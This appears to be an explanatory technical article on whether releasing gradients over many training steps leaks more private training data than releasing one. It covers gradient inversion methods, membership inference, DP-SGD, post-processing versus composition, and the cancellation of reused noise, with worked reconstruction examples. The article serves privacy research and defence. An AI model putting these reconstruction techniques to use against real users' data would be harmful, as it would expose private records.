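# Does releasing gradients at every training step leak more about the training data than releasing one?

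## What does a released gradient reveal, and who gets to see it?

Gradient leakage is the disclosure of private training data through the gradients computed from it. A gradient is a vector with one number per model parameter, equal to the rate at which the training loss rises as that parameter increases. Training a neural network means computing a gradient from the data, moving the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and repeating this thousands of times. Some systems share these gradients with other parties. In federated learning, the best-known case, phones or hospitals keep their records and send gradients to a central server that maintains a shared model. An observer of a single gradient can sometimes reconstruct the photograph or sentence it was computed from. A photograph usually contributes to many gradients during training, and whether the whole series reveals more than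 a single gradient depends on what the trainer releases, how often training uses the photograph, and how much random noise each step includes.

### From gradients to models and back

An example is one record in the training data, such as an image with its label. The training loss is the average of the losses on all N examples. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe the usual way to reduce it, mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Step t draws a random batch B of examples and averages their gradients at the current parameters θ(t):

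g(t) = (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ(t), x_i), summing over the examples x_i in B.

It then moves the parameters:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(t),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An epoch is the number of steps it takes to process N examples, which is N/|B|. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch lasts 500 steps, and a run of 90 epochs uses each example about 90 times in 45,000 steps.

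The parameters after a given step are an iterate. Solving the update rule for the gradient gives

g(t) = (θ(t) − θ(t+1)) / η,

so anyone who knows η and holds two successive iterates can compute the gradient between them. If a parameter falls from 0.730 to 0.728 at η = 0.01, its entry in the gradient was 0.2. Without η the observer still has the gradient up to a scale factor. The algebra also runs the other way, since the starting parameters and all the gradients together give every iterate. Publishing every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) therefore amounts to publishing every gradient, and the word transcript covers either sequence.

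This is exact for plain gradient descent with a checkpoint at each step. If a developer saves only every thousandth model, subtraction gives the sum of a thousand gradients, each computed at different parameters. With momentum, each update blends the new gradient with older ones, but an observer who has the unbroken sequence and the blending coefficient can still recover each gradient. Adam, a popular optimiser, makes recovery harder because it divides each coordinate of the update by a running measure of the size of that coordinate's gradient. Its first step moves nearly every parameter by about η whatever the gradient's magnitude, so subtraction at that step gives little beyond the signs of the gradient's coordinates.

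The same method works on other quantities that a model stores. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) applied it to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations by their mean and variance and keeps running averages of both. The server knows the running mean it sent to the client and the one it received back. At the default setting, ten times the new value minus nine times the old one is the exact mean of the client's private batch, provided the client took a single step.

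### Who sees one gradient, the transcript or the last model

An observer may see one gradient, the full transcript of gradients, or only the final parameters. Researchers call the third case last-iterate release, or the hidden-state setting because the intermediate models stay secret.

What someone can see depends mostly on their place in the system. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, someone with root access to the server can inspect the gradient updates of all rounds. A participating client can read the model iterates in the rounds it joins, and the rest of the world gets the final model, which may be on hundreds of millions of devices. How much the server receives about a particular person depends on how often the device or organisation holding their data takes part. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in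 Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) distinguishes federations of organisations, which remain available throughout training, from federations of phones, any of which may appear only once. However long training lasts, the server receives one gradient from a phone that appears once, and perhaps hundreds from an organisation such as a hospital.

If a developer publishes every checkpoint, anyone who reads them has the transcript, though it contains only batch averages and never a single client's contribution. A user who downloads a finished model has the last iterate, and a user who can only query it has less. The trainer can often choose the setting. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that trainers can enforce last-iterate release by computing their own gradients and not publishing checkpoints. A federated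 system that sends gradients to a server in the clear does not have that option.

### How a single gradient exposes an example

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of training examples from released gradients. In its simplest form it takes one division. Consider a neuron in a fully connected layer, which receives an input vector x and computes z = w·x + b from its weights w and its bias b. Let c be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. By the chain rule,

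∂ℓ/∂w = c·x and ∂ℓ/∂b = c.

The attacker does not know c, but dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels it and leaves x. If x = (0.2, 0.9) and c = −0.5, the weight gradient is (−0.1, −0.45) and the bias gradient is −0.5, so the division gives (0.2, 0.9). The learning rate also cancels, so the attacker can recover x equally well from two successive checkpoints. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) credits the observation to Phong and colleagues in 2018. The division works only if c is not zero, and it recovers the example itself only when the layer is the first in the network. In deeper layers, x is an internal representation.

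With one example in the batch the answer is exact. With more, each example adds its own term to both numerator and denominator, and Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write the quotient as a weighted sum

Σ α_j·x_j, with α_j = c_j / Σ c_k.

The weights add up to one but need not be positive. Two examples with c = 0.3 and c = −0.1 give 1.5·x_1 − 0.5·x_2. Because one weight is negative, the result is not an average of the two pictures, and its pixels may lie outside the valid range. This mixing is why larger batches protect the inputs, but the protection is incomplete because every neuron supplies a different mixture of the same inputs. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use the fact that the weights add up to one to narrow the search for the original inputs.

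Single examples can sometimes be recovered from a batch's gradient too. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when z is negative and then contribute nothing to the gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a given neuron, the other examples' terms are zero and the division returns that example exactly. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use this in a cascading attack, which recovers the isolated examples, computes what each must have contributed to the gradient, subtracts it, and looks for neurons at which only one unknown example now remains. Before subtracting, the attack runs each candidate through the server's own copy of the model and checks that some label reproduces the observed bias gradient. A mixture of examples fails this check.

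They tested this on a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons at random initialisation, using one noiseless gradient and a server that only reads what it receives. The attack recovered 99.7% of ImageNet images at batch size 64 and 94.7% at 128, but 17.5% at 256. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recovered 48.4% at 64 and 1.7% at 128. In one batch of 256, the cascade removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive passes, then stalled after recovering 61. A malicious server, which alters the parameters before sending them out, recovered more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred on many of the datasets by adjusting the biases so that suitable numbers of examples activated each neuron.

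Most modern image models do not begin with a fully connected layer that reads the whole picture. Against these an attacker usually falls back on gradient matching, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker starts from a guess x′, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts x′ to minimise the distance

d(∇ℓ(θ, x′), g).

The evidence here is much less alarming. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error, with a term that grows with the square root of batch size and image resolution. Their proof assumes a strongly convex matching objective, which deep networks rarely have, so the rate is a guide at best, though their experiments agree with its direction. Valadi and colleagues then tested five modern architectures trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, giving the attacker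 nearly every advantage, with a batch of one, known labels and no noise. Only Swin-T yielded a picture with recognisable structure, while ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T gave almost pure noise. Their conclusion is limited to images, servers that follow the protocol, and attackers without a generative model of the client's data.

Text seems to be more exposed. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that its attack on the language model BERT weakens as batches grow from 64 to 128 but still recovers a substantial amount of private text. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is one of the clients, who see only an aggregate of everyone's updates. This attack also subtracts each recovered sentence and searches the remainder, and it recovers up to 80.2% of sentences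 word for word, with no false recoveries.

These results conflict less than they appear to. One exact gradient can contain enough information to recover a whole batch, but whether an attacker can recover it depends on the first layer, the batch size and the kind of data. A reconstruction may fail only because the search did not find the data, even though the gradient contains it.

### Reconstruction and membership

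Reconstruction is one measure of leakage, scored by how many examples an attacker recovers and how closely. Membership inference is a more modest attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) says this attack reveals a single bit of information. That bit can matter a good deal if, for example, every record in the dataset belongs to a patient of one clinic.

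Inferring membership is also easier than reconstructing a record, because the attacker already has the candidate record and doesn't need to search for it. The attacker computes the candidate's gradient at the known parameters and tests whether the released gradient points partly in the same direction. An image model that resists gradient matching may still be vulnerable to this test. Researchers score membership attacks by the share of true members that the attacker identifies (the true-positive rate) and the share of non-members that the attacker mistakes for members (the false-positive rate).

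### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on every such attack at once. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ in one example. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

This means that the presence of one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean less leakage. Abadi and colleagues say two datasets "differ in one example" when one contains an extra example, while *Beyond Membership* (2025) studies the substitution of one example for another. A guarantee under either convention implies one under the other up to a constant factor, as Modi and colleagues note, but ε values under the two conventions are not directly comparable.

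The inequality means that the true-positive rate of any membership test is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ (*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, 2026). With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who tolerates a 1% false-positive rate identifies at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, so the bound at the same false-positive rate exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. It limits only attackers who require a much lower false-positive rate.

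A noiseless gradient over the full dataset has no differential privacy guarantee. The dataset determines its value, so if D and D′ give different gradients, the set S containing only D's gradient has probability 1 under D and 0 under D′, and the inequality holds only if δ = 1. A single exact gradient already has the worst possible δ, so differential privacy cannot show whether releasing a thousand leaks more.

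DP-SGD, the standard private training method, repairs this by changing each step. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, a step does the following:

1. It includes each of the N examples in the batch independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. It computes a separate gradient g_i for each example in the batch and clips it to length at most C, replacing it with ḡ_i = g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C).
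3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and divides by L: g̃(t) = (1/L)·(Σ ḡ_i + N(0, σ²C²I)).
4. It updates the model with the noisy result: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g̃(t).

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC in each coordinate, so the noise multiplier σ is the ratio of that standard deviation to the largest possible contribution of one example.

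*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the usual analysis of a single step as a game. A challenger runs the step on one of two neighbouring datasets, and an adversary who knows both datasets, q and σ must tell which one was used. If q = 1, the example that differs between them is certain to take part when it is in the data. Assume also that its clipped gradient has the full length C. The adversary subtracts the other examples' contributions, leaving either noise alone or noise plus a vector of length C. Along the direction of that vector, the two possibilities are bell curves whose centres are 1/σ standard deviations apart. At σ = 1, an adversary who accepts 5% false positives detects the example 26% of the time when it is present. At σ = 4, this falls to 8%, only slightly above the 5% expected from guessing.

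The privacy guarantee depends on who adds the noise as much as on how much they add. If the server adds it after collecting the clients' gradients, the server has still seen the exact gradients, and the guarantee protects only against people who see the noisy output. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* therefore allows for a system with one ε for the server's administrator and a smaller one for the analysts who see the results.

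The ε that developers quote for a finished DP-SGD run combines the bounds for all its steps by rules known as composition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that this analysis assumes an observer who sees every intermediate model, even though most people who train with DP-SGD release only the final one.

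## Are later gradients just post-processing of the first one?

Anyone who knows the starting parameters θ(0), the learning rate η and the first gradient g(0) can compute the second model, because θ(1) = θ(0) − η·g(0). The second gradient comes from the second model, the third model from the second gradient, and so on, so the whole sequence seems to follow from g(0). If it did, the later gradients would reveal nothing more about the training data, and someone who saw a thousand gradients would learn no more than someone who saw only the first.

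The principle behind the argument is correct, and much of private machine learning depends on it. Post-processing is any computation on a released output that does not use the private data again. The standard reference for the theorem about it is *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* by Dwork and Roth (2014). Take a mechanism M that is (ε, δ)-differentially private and a function f whose only input is M's output. Then f(M(D)) is (ε, δ)-differentially private too. The proof takes one line. The result f(M(D)) falls in a set S exactly when M(D) falls in f⁻¹(S), the set of outputs that f sends into S, and the privacy inequality holds for every set of outputs:

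Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ f⁻¹(S)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ f⁻¹(S)] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

If f is random, the same argument applies to each outcome of its randomness, provided that randomness is independent of the data. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela argue in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) that any sensible definition of privacy needs this property, post-processing immunity, because an attacker could otherwise weaken a guarantee just by computing on the output.

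The counterpart in information theory is the data-processing inequality. The mutual information I(D; Y) measures how much observing Y reduces uncertainty about D on average. If Z depends on D only through Y, then I(D; Z) ≤ I(D; Y), and someone who already has Y learns nothing more about D from Z.

### The step that goes back to the data

The second model meets the condition of both theorems. The second gradient does not, because it has two inputs. With F(θ; D) for the training loss on the data D,

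g(1) = ∇F(θ(1); D).

The observer knows θ(1) but not D, and the trainer has to use D again to compute the gradient at θ(1). Choosing θ(1) based on the first gradient reveals nothing new about D, but the gradient computed there may reveal a good deal.

The proof fails at the same step. The function f that turns g(0) into g(1) contains D, so it changes when D is replaced by the neighbouring dataset D′. The set f⁻¹(S) then changes too, but the privacy inequality compares the probabilities of a single set. Räisä and colleagues state the post-processing property for processing "without further access to the input data".

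Brown and Provan's lecture notes, *DP Gradient Descent* (2026), treat this situation as an algorithm A(x) followed by an algorithm B(x, A(x)), where x is the dataset. If each is ε-differentially private, the pair is 2ε-differentially private by adaptive composition. The pair would stay at ε if B were only post-processing, but B uses the dataset again. In *DataGuard* (2026), a design for private training hardware, the updated weights inherit the noisy gradient's (ε, δ) guarantee by post-processing, while T rounds on the same dataset have a (Tε, Tδ) guarantee by composition. *Solo* (2021) describes a tool that automatically checks programs for differential privacy. For k iterations of gradient descent, it multiplies the privacy bound for one iteration by k.

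Programmers sometimes have trouble telling when a computation returns to the data. In a question on the forum of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, *Does Autograd need the input tensor when performing the backward pass?*, a research team notes that nobody may use the original data again after privatising it, and asks whether the backward pass, which computes gradients, does so. It does, because the software needs the input x to compute the weight gradient c·x. Whether this matters depends on where the trainer adds noise. If the trainer adds noise to x before passing it to the network, both passes use the noisy copy. If the trainer adds noise at a hidden layer, the first layer's gradient still contains the clean x. DP-SGD adds noise after the backward pass, so using the data repeatedly within a step is harmless, but the next step is a new release and needs its own noise.

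### What each further gradient adds

The chain rule for mutual information gives the correct account of a transcript of T gradients:

I(D; g(0), …, g(T−1)) = I(D; g(0)) + Σ I(D; g(t) | g(0), …, g(t−1)), summing over t = 1, …, T−1.

The term for step t is the information that g(t) adds for an observer who already has every earlier gradient. No term can be negative, so a transcript never reveals less than its first gradient. Discarding the later gradients is post-processing, so by the theorem, a guarantee for the whole transcript also holds for g(0) alone. The mistaken argument needs the converse, that a guarantee for g(0) also holds for the whole transcript.

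The two sides are equal only if every term in the sum is zero, meaning each later gradient is independent of the data given the earlier ones. This is true whether or not the gradients are noisy and however often training uses an example. The total is also bounded when the data has finite precision, because no transcript can contain more information about D than D itself does.

*Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the chain rule for mutual information to a client that sends its parameters to a server every round. The server's averaging adds no information about the client's data if the other clients' contributions are independent of that data, because averaging is then post-processing. The client's own training, however, adds a term in every round. For data with d coordinates, the mean squared error of any reconstruction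 is at least a constant times e^(−2I/d), where I is the information the attacker holds about the data. If a round adds 0.1 units of information per coordinate, this floor drops by 18%, though an actual attack may have a much larger error than the floor. With exact parameters and continuous data, the paper's formula for information gives infinity after one round, so it can compare one round with many only when the client adds noise.

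The derivation replaces "given all earlier rounds" with "given the current model", which is doubtful. All rounds depend on the same D, so earlier gradients help predict later ones even when the current model is known. Dropping them from the condition counts shared information twice. The upper bound still holds, because if no round can transmit more than κ, then n rounds cannot transmit more than n·κ, though the true total may be much lower.

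Some experimental evidence suggests that the later terms are positive in practice. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a server that sees only the average of all users' updates, without added noise. They split MNIST among 50 users, 1,200 digits each, trained a linear model, and used a neural network to estimate the mutual information between one user's data and all the averages so far. The estimate rose in proportion to the number of rounds. When plain gradient averaging reached 85% accuracy, it had leaked 0.11% of the information in the user's data. At their estimate of 567 bits per digit, that is about 750 bits across 1,200 images. Neural estimates of mutual information are rough, and linear growth is perhaps to be expected when the leakage is so far below its maximum. Still, the estimates kept rising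 after the first round, whereas they would have levelled off if later gradients were just post-processing of the first.

### When the first gradient already determines the data

Later gradients sometimes add no information beyond the first. Suppose a client trains on the same single image at every step, sends exact gradients, and uses a network whose first layer is fully connected. The attacker can recover the image from the first gradient by dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient, and can find the label by trying each possible one. With the image and label, the attacker could have computed every later gradient without receiving it.

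All of these conditions matter. If the next step uses a different batch, the first gradient contains no information about the new images in it. If the client adds Gaussian noise, no single gradient determines the data exactly. If the attacker has to search for the data, a second gradient may help the search even though it adds no information.

Attacks also tend to work better on early gradients. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) reports much weaker reconstruction from gradients stolen in later rounds, and attributes this to gradients shrinking towards zero as the model fits its training examples. This result measures how much a late gradient reveals on its own, but one that is nearly useless alone can still provide information missing from an early one. For example, in linear regression, a second exact gradient can separate an input from its target when the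 first gives only their product.

### When training works from one noisy summary

Later gradients also add nothing when the trainer makes a summary of the data private once and computes all gradients from it. Linear regression allows this because its gradient is

(XᵀX·θ − Xᵀy)/N,

where the rows of X are the examples' features and y holds their targets. The data enter only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. A trainer can add noise to these two objects, call the results A and b, and use (A·θ − b)/N as the gradient from then on. Every example contributes to every step, yet ten million steps have the same ε as the single release of A and b, because no step goes back to X or y.

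*Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a method without gradients. Each client adds noise to its data matrix once and then uses only the noisy matrix for smoothing, model building and prediction, so the method needs no per-round privacy accounting. Tan and colleagues likewise train on a noisy copy D̃ of the data, so a round can reveal at most I(D; D̃) about the data. If the client uses the same copy in every round, that limit holds for the entire transcript. The limit grows with the number of rounds if the client draws fresh noise each time, because the attacker receives evidence from many independently noised copies and can average much of the noise away.

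Releasing the records themselves privately takes more noise than releasing a summary such as XᵀX, which a single record can change only by a limited amount if the features have limited length. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) note in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* that a record's values can change across their whole range, so properly private copies of individual records differ greatly from the originals. A deep network has no known small summary that yields its gradient at every θ, so private deep learning usually adds noise at each step instead.

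### When an example takes part in only one step

Suppose training releases a noisy gradient at every step and uses a particular photograph only at step 5, on a schedule that does not depend on the data. Compare two runs whose datasets differ only in that photograph. The runs behave identically until step 5, and the gradient released at that step has a privacy guarantee of ε. Later steps use only the released gradients and other examples, which are the same in both datasets. For this photograph, everything after step 5 is therefore post-processing, and the guarantee stays at ε however long training continues.

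Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) begin their tutorial, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, with this setting, which they call streaming. It also arises when institutions train a model together, as in *Differentially Private Federated Learning for Cancer Prediction* (2021), where two clients take turns training. The analysis counts every step a client takes toward that client's privacy loss and treats the other client's steps as post-processing.

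A single pass through the data meets the condition, but a second pass breaks it. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that successive epochs use the same data, so their privacy losses add up. The result also applies to a single example, and one person may contribute many. Someone with 200 photographs in the dataset can take part in 200 steps even if training uses each photograph once. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues criticise Apple for a similar mistake, treating data collected from one person on different days as independent.

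When an attacker does not know the other examples, a later gradient can expose an example that training used only in an earlier step. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − x)², whose gradient is θ − x. Training starts at θ(0) = 0 with learning rate η = 0.1, and the first batch contains x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The exact average gradient is −3.5, so the attacker learns that the two numbers add up to 7 but cannot separate them. The model moves to θ(1) = 0.35. The next step uses x₂ alone and releases the gradient −2.65, so the attacker can compute x₂ = 0.35 + 2.65 = 3 and then x₁ = 7 − 3 = 4.

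Differential privacy's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other example. *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022) quotes a formulation by Smith and Ullman in which the guarantee holds "no matter what they know ahead of time". If the first step had carried noise, its ε for x₁ would already have covered an attacker who could subtract x₂'s contribution. An attacker who discovered x₂ later could then learn more about x₁ from that step, but never more than ε allowed.

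Averaging without noise gives no such assurance. Elkordy and colleagues consider a server that colludes with some of the users and subtracts their updates from the average. Their bound on leakage per round contains the term log(N/(N−1)), where N is the number of users whose updates the server does not know. This term grows by a factor of about 13 when N falls from 20 to 2, and it is infinite when only the target is left.

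### Reusing one noise vector

If every fresh noisy gradient adds to the privacy loss, a trainer might instead draw one noise vector z and add it at every step. Reusing noise helps when the same quantity is released repeatedly. An attacker who sees that quantity 100 times with independent noise can average the answers and reduce the noise tenfold, but if the noise is also the same, the 100 answers are identical and reveal no more than one. *A Blockchain-Based Approach for Saving and Tracking Differential-Privacy Cost* (2020) analyses the reuse of old noise when a new query repeats an earlier one.

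Training does not repeat its query, because each gradient belongs to a different model. The first two releases are

g̃(0) = ∇F(θ(0)) + z and g̃(1) = ∇F(θ(1)) + z,

and subtracting them gives

g̃(0) − g̃(1) = ∇F(θ(0)) − ∇F(θ(1)).

Subtracting one released gradient from the other cancels the noise, however large it is. Suppose the data consist of one record with feature a = 3 and target y = 5, the loss is ½(aθ − y)², and the same noise z = 40 is added to both gradients. At θ(0) = 0 the true gradient is −15 and the trainer releases 25. With η = 0.01 the model moves to θ(1) = −0.25, where the true gradient is −17.25 and the trainer releases 22.75. The difference between the releases is 2.25, which equals a²·(θ(0) − θ(1)). Dividing by 0.25 gives a² = 9, so the observer knows the feature up to its sign. The noise still hides the target, but the privacy guarantee fails because the difference is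 as noiseless as an exact gradient and has the same worst possible δ of 1.

The shortcut happens to be safe for the loss ½(θ − x)². The difference between the first two gradients is θ(0) − θ(1), which the observer already knew, and every later release is a function of the first. In effect, the trainer has added noise to x once and trained on the noisy value.

The same cancellation occurred in Diffix, a commercial system for database queries. Diffix generated part of its noise from the text of each search condition, so repeating a query returned the same answer and averaging didn't remove the noise. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) subtracted the answers to two queries that shared most of their conditions, which cancelled the noise for the shared conditions. On a synthetic dataset chosen to suit the attack, they inferred a private attribute with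 89.4% accuracy from five known attributes. The attack also exploited noise that depended on which people matched the query.

Noise can be correlated across steps if the privacy analysis accounts for it. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's noise from the current step's noise, so that less of it builds up in the model. An observer can partly undo the subtraction by combining releases, so the analysis counts one example's possible influence as 1 + λ + λ² + …, with one term for each step so far. At λ = 0.5 the sum approaches 2, and the trainer needs twice the noise for the same guarantee. At λ = 1 the sum grows with every step.

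Pillutla and colleagues give the general construction, which stacks the gradients as the rows of a matrix G, multiplies G by an invertible matrix C, and adds independent noise Z to the product. The amount of noise depends on how much one example can change CG across all the steps that use it. Multiplying the result by C⁻¹ is post-processing and gives G + C⁻¹Z, the true gradients with correlated noise. Using the same noise vector z at every step would require C⁻¹Z to have identical rows, which no invertible C can produce from independent noise.

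### What a trainer can do with noisy gradients

A trainer can reuse a released noisy gradient as often as they like without further privacy loss. Momentum is the simplest case. In *Dopamine* (2021), a system for federated learning between hospitals, the momentum term is a weighted sum of earlier noisy gradients, so it adds no privacy loss. The same reasoning applies to Adam and similar optimisers. In the lecture slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning From an Optimization Lens*, Razaviyayn explains that the gradient is the only part of the update that depends on the data, so once it is private, the method is straightforward to extend to other optimisers.

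Averaging all the iterates with fixed weights also reveals nothing beyond the iterates themselves. Picking the iterate with the lowest loss on the private training set does leak more, because the trainer must use the data again. Similarly, in DP-SGD, dividing the noisy sum by the intended batch size L is post-processing, but dividing it by the number of examples actually drawn is not, since that number depends on the dataset.

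Post-processing preserves a privacy guarantee but does not strengthen it against someone who has seen the original release. *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction* (2026) makes this point about networks in which participants mix their models. The mixing is post-processing of noisy updates, so it gives no extra privacy against someone who sees the full transcript.

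The final model is a function of the transcript and the starting parameters, so any (ε, δ) guarantee for the transcript also covers the final model. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) refines this argument. It bounds the leakage of the final model by the joint leakage of that model and some of the random quantities from the last stretch of training, which is a smaller collection than the full transcript. The resulting bound can be much lower than the bound for everything the trainer computed.

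## How much do exact gradients from several steps add?

Suppose a client trains a linear model with two parameters on a single record, which has features x = (3, 4) and target y = 10. The loss is ½(x·θ − y)², so the gradient is the prediction error times the features:

g(θ) = (x·θ − y)·x.

At every step, the client computes a gradient on the record and sends it to a server without adding noise. The server knows the starting point θ(0) = 0 and the learning rate η = 0.01, but not x or y.

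At θ(0) the model predicts zero, so the error is −10 and the gradient is (−30, −40). This gives the server only the product y·x = (30, 40). Any pair (c·x, y/c) with c ≠ 0 would have produced the same gradient, such as features (6, 8) with target 5.

The update moves the model to θ(1) = (0.3, 0.4), where the prediction is 2.5, the error is −7.5 and the gradient is (−22.5, −30). The alternatives now fail. With features (6, 8) and target 5, the model would already predict the target exactly and the second gradient would be zero. To find the right scale, the server compares the two gradients. If the error before a step is e, the error after it is

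x·(θ − η·e·x) − y = e·(1 − η‖x‖²),

so each gradient equals the previous one times 1 − η‖x‖². Here the ratio is 0.75, which gives ‖x‖² = 25 and ‖x‖ = 5. The first gradient has length |y|·‖x‖ = 50, so |y| = 10. The record is either (3, 4) with target 10 or (−3, −4) with target −10.

Later gradients can't reveal the sign, because both candidates produce the same gradient at every θ. The third gradient is (−16.875, −22.5), which is 0.75 times the second, and the server could have computed it in advance. In the chain rule for mutual information, the second gradient's term is positive and all later terms are zero.

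*Secure Federated Matrix Factorization* (2019) describes the same weakness in a recommendation system. Each user keeps their ratings and a taste vector private, and sends the server gradients for the items they rated. Each gradient is the taste vector times a prediction error, and the server can infer the ratings from two consecutive steps. Because ratings are positive, the server can also rule out the solution with the signs flipped.

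The example depends on the model having no bias term. If the model had one, an attacker could have divided the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get x at the first step, and then worked out y, as *SSGD* (2020) notes.

### The ceiling in linear regression

Now let the client use n records with d features at every step. With X for the features and y for the targets, the average gradient is again

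g(θ) = (XᵀX·θ − Xᵀy)/n.

If the server knows n, each gradient gives it d linear equations in the entries of XᵀX and Xᵀy. Subtracting the first gradient from a later one removes Xᵀy:

n·(g(t) − g(0)) = XᵀX·(θ(t) − θ(0)).

Each difference therefore shows how XᵀX acts in one direction. Differences in d independent directions give the whole matrix, and any single gradient then gives Xᵀy. This takes d + 1 gradients, computed at points whose d differences from the first point are linearly independent. The server can then compute the gradient at any θ, so further gradients add nothing. With 10,000 records and 100 features, 101 gradients give the 5,150 distinct entries of XᵀX and Xᵀy, while the dataset contains 1,010,000 numbers.

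The opening example has d = 2 but needed only two gradients, because the server knew there was a single record. When n is smaller than d, n + 1 gradients usually suffice. Gradient descent may never reach d + 1 suitable points. For instance, if XᵀX is a multiple of the identity matrix, the model moves along a straight line and the server can't determine how the matrix acts in other directions. In federated learning, updates from other clients usually move the model off that line.

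Clients often take several steps before replying, so the server sees only the total change. This does not protect a client that uses all its records at every local step. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, show that K such steps change the model by W·(θ* − θ). Here θ* is the model that best fits the client's own data, and W is a matrix that stays the same in every round. Each exchange again gives d linear equations, and d + 1 exchanges reveal θ* exactly. At a small enough learning rate W also determines XᵀX, because

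W = I − (I − η·XᵀX/n)^K,

and the matrix in brackets is then the only K-th root with no negative eigenvalues.

In the worst case, the server needs almost as many exchanges. Diana and colleagues construct a client whose data affect one more coordinate of the model in each round, so two different datasets produce identical messages until round d − 1. *Local Model Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning and their Uses* (2022) has the same lower bound.

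Knowing θ* helps an attacker who has most of each record and wants the rest. Suppose the server knows everything about a client's customers except whether each one smokes. It can try both values for each customer and keep the value that θ* fits better. Diana and colleagues prove that the share of correct guesses is at least 1 − 4E/w², where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and w is its coefficient for smoking. With E = 0.01 and w = 1, the server guesses correctly for at least 96% of customers.

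### What the ceiling leaves hidden

An orthogonal matrix Q represents a rotation or reflection and satisfies QᵀQ = I. Replacing X with QX and y with Qy therefore changes neither XᵀX nor Xᵀy, so every gradient stays the same. For a single record, Q can only be 1 or −1, which is the sign ambiguity in the opening example. For several records, Q can also mix them. For example, two records with one feature each, 3 and 4, and targets 10 and 5 have the summed gradient 25θ − 50, and so do two records with features 5 and 0 and targets 10 and −5. A server cannot distinguish these datasets, no matter how many steps of gradients it receives. If n exceeds d, the gradients also don't depend on the part of y that no linear model can fit.

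A bias term reduces this protection because it acts as an extra feature that equals 1 in every record, and Q must leave that column unchanged. With two records, Q can only leave them as they are or swap them, so the gradients reveal both records completely, apart from their order, provided their features differ. With three or more records, a continuous range of alternatives remains.

Knowing something about the data can also rule out alternatives. *Quantification of the Leakage in Federated Learning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies two parties who train together on features that are all 0 or 1, as in some genetic data. They use a quadratic approximation to the logistic loss, so the gradient again depends only on XᵀX and Xᵀy. One party subtracts its own gradient from the shared average to get the other's, and the other party uses the same batch every time. Li and colleagues say d gradients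 are enough, although each row of the equations has d + 1 unknowns.

For such data, the diagonal of XᵀX gives the number of records with each feature, and the other entries give the number with each pair of features. Li and colleagues write these counts as linear constraints on zero-one variables and use a standard solver to find the records. The solver recovered batches of three records in under a second and a batch of 11 records with 20 features in 27 minutes. With only five features, batches of nine or 11 records had several solutions. Different sets of records can have the same counts, as 110, 101, 011 and 000 do with 111, 100, 010 and 001. If all the targets are equal, every gradient is also the same for these two sets.

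### Mini-batches and nonlinear models

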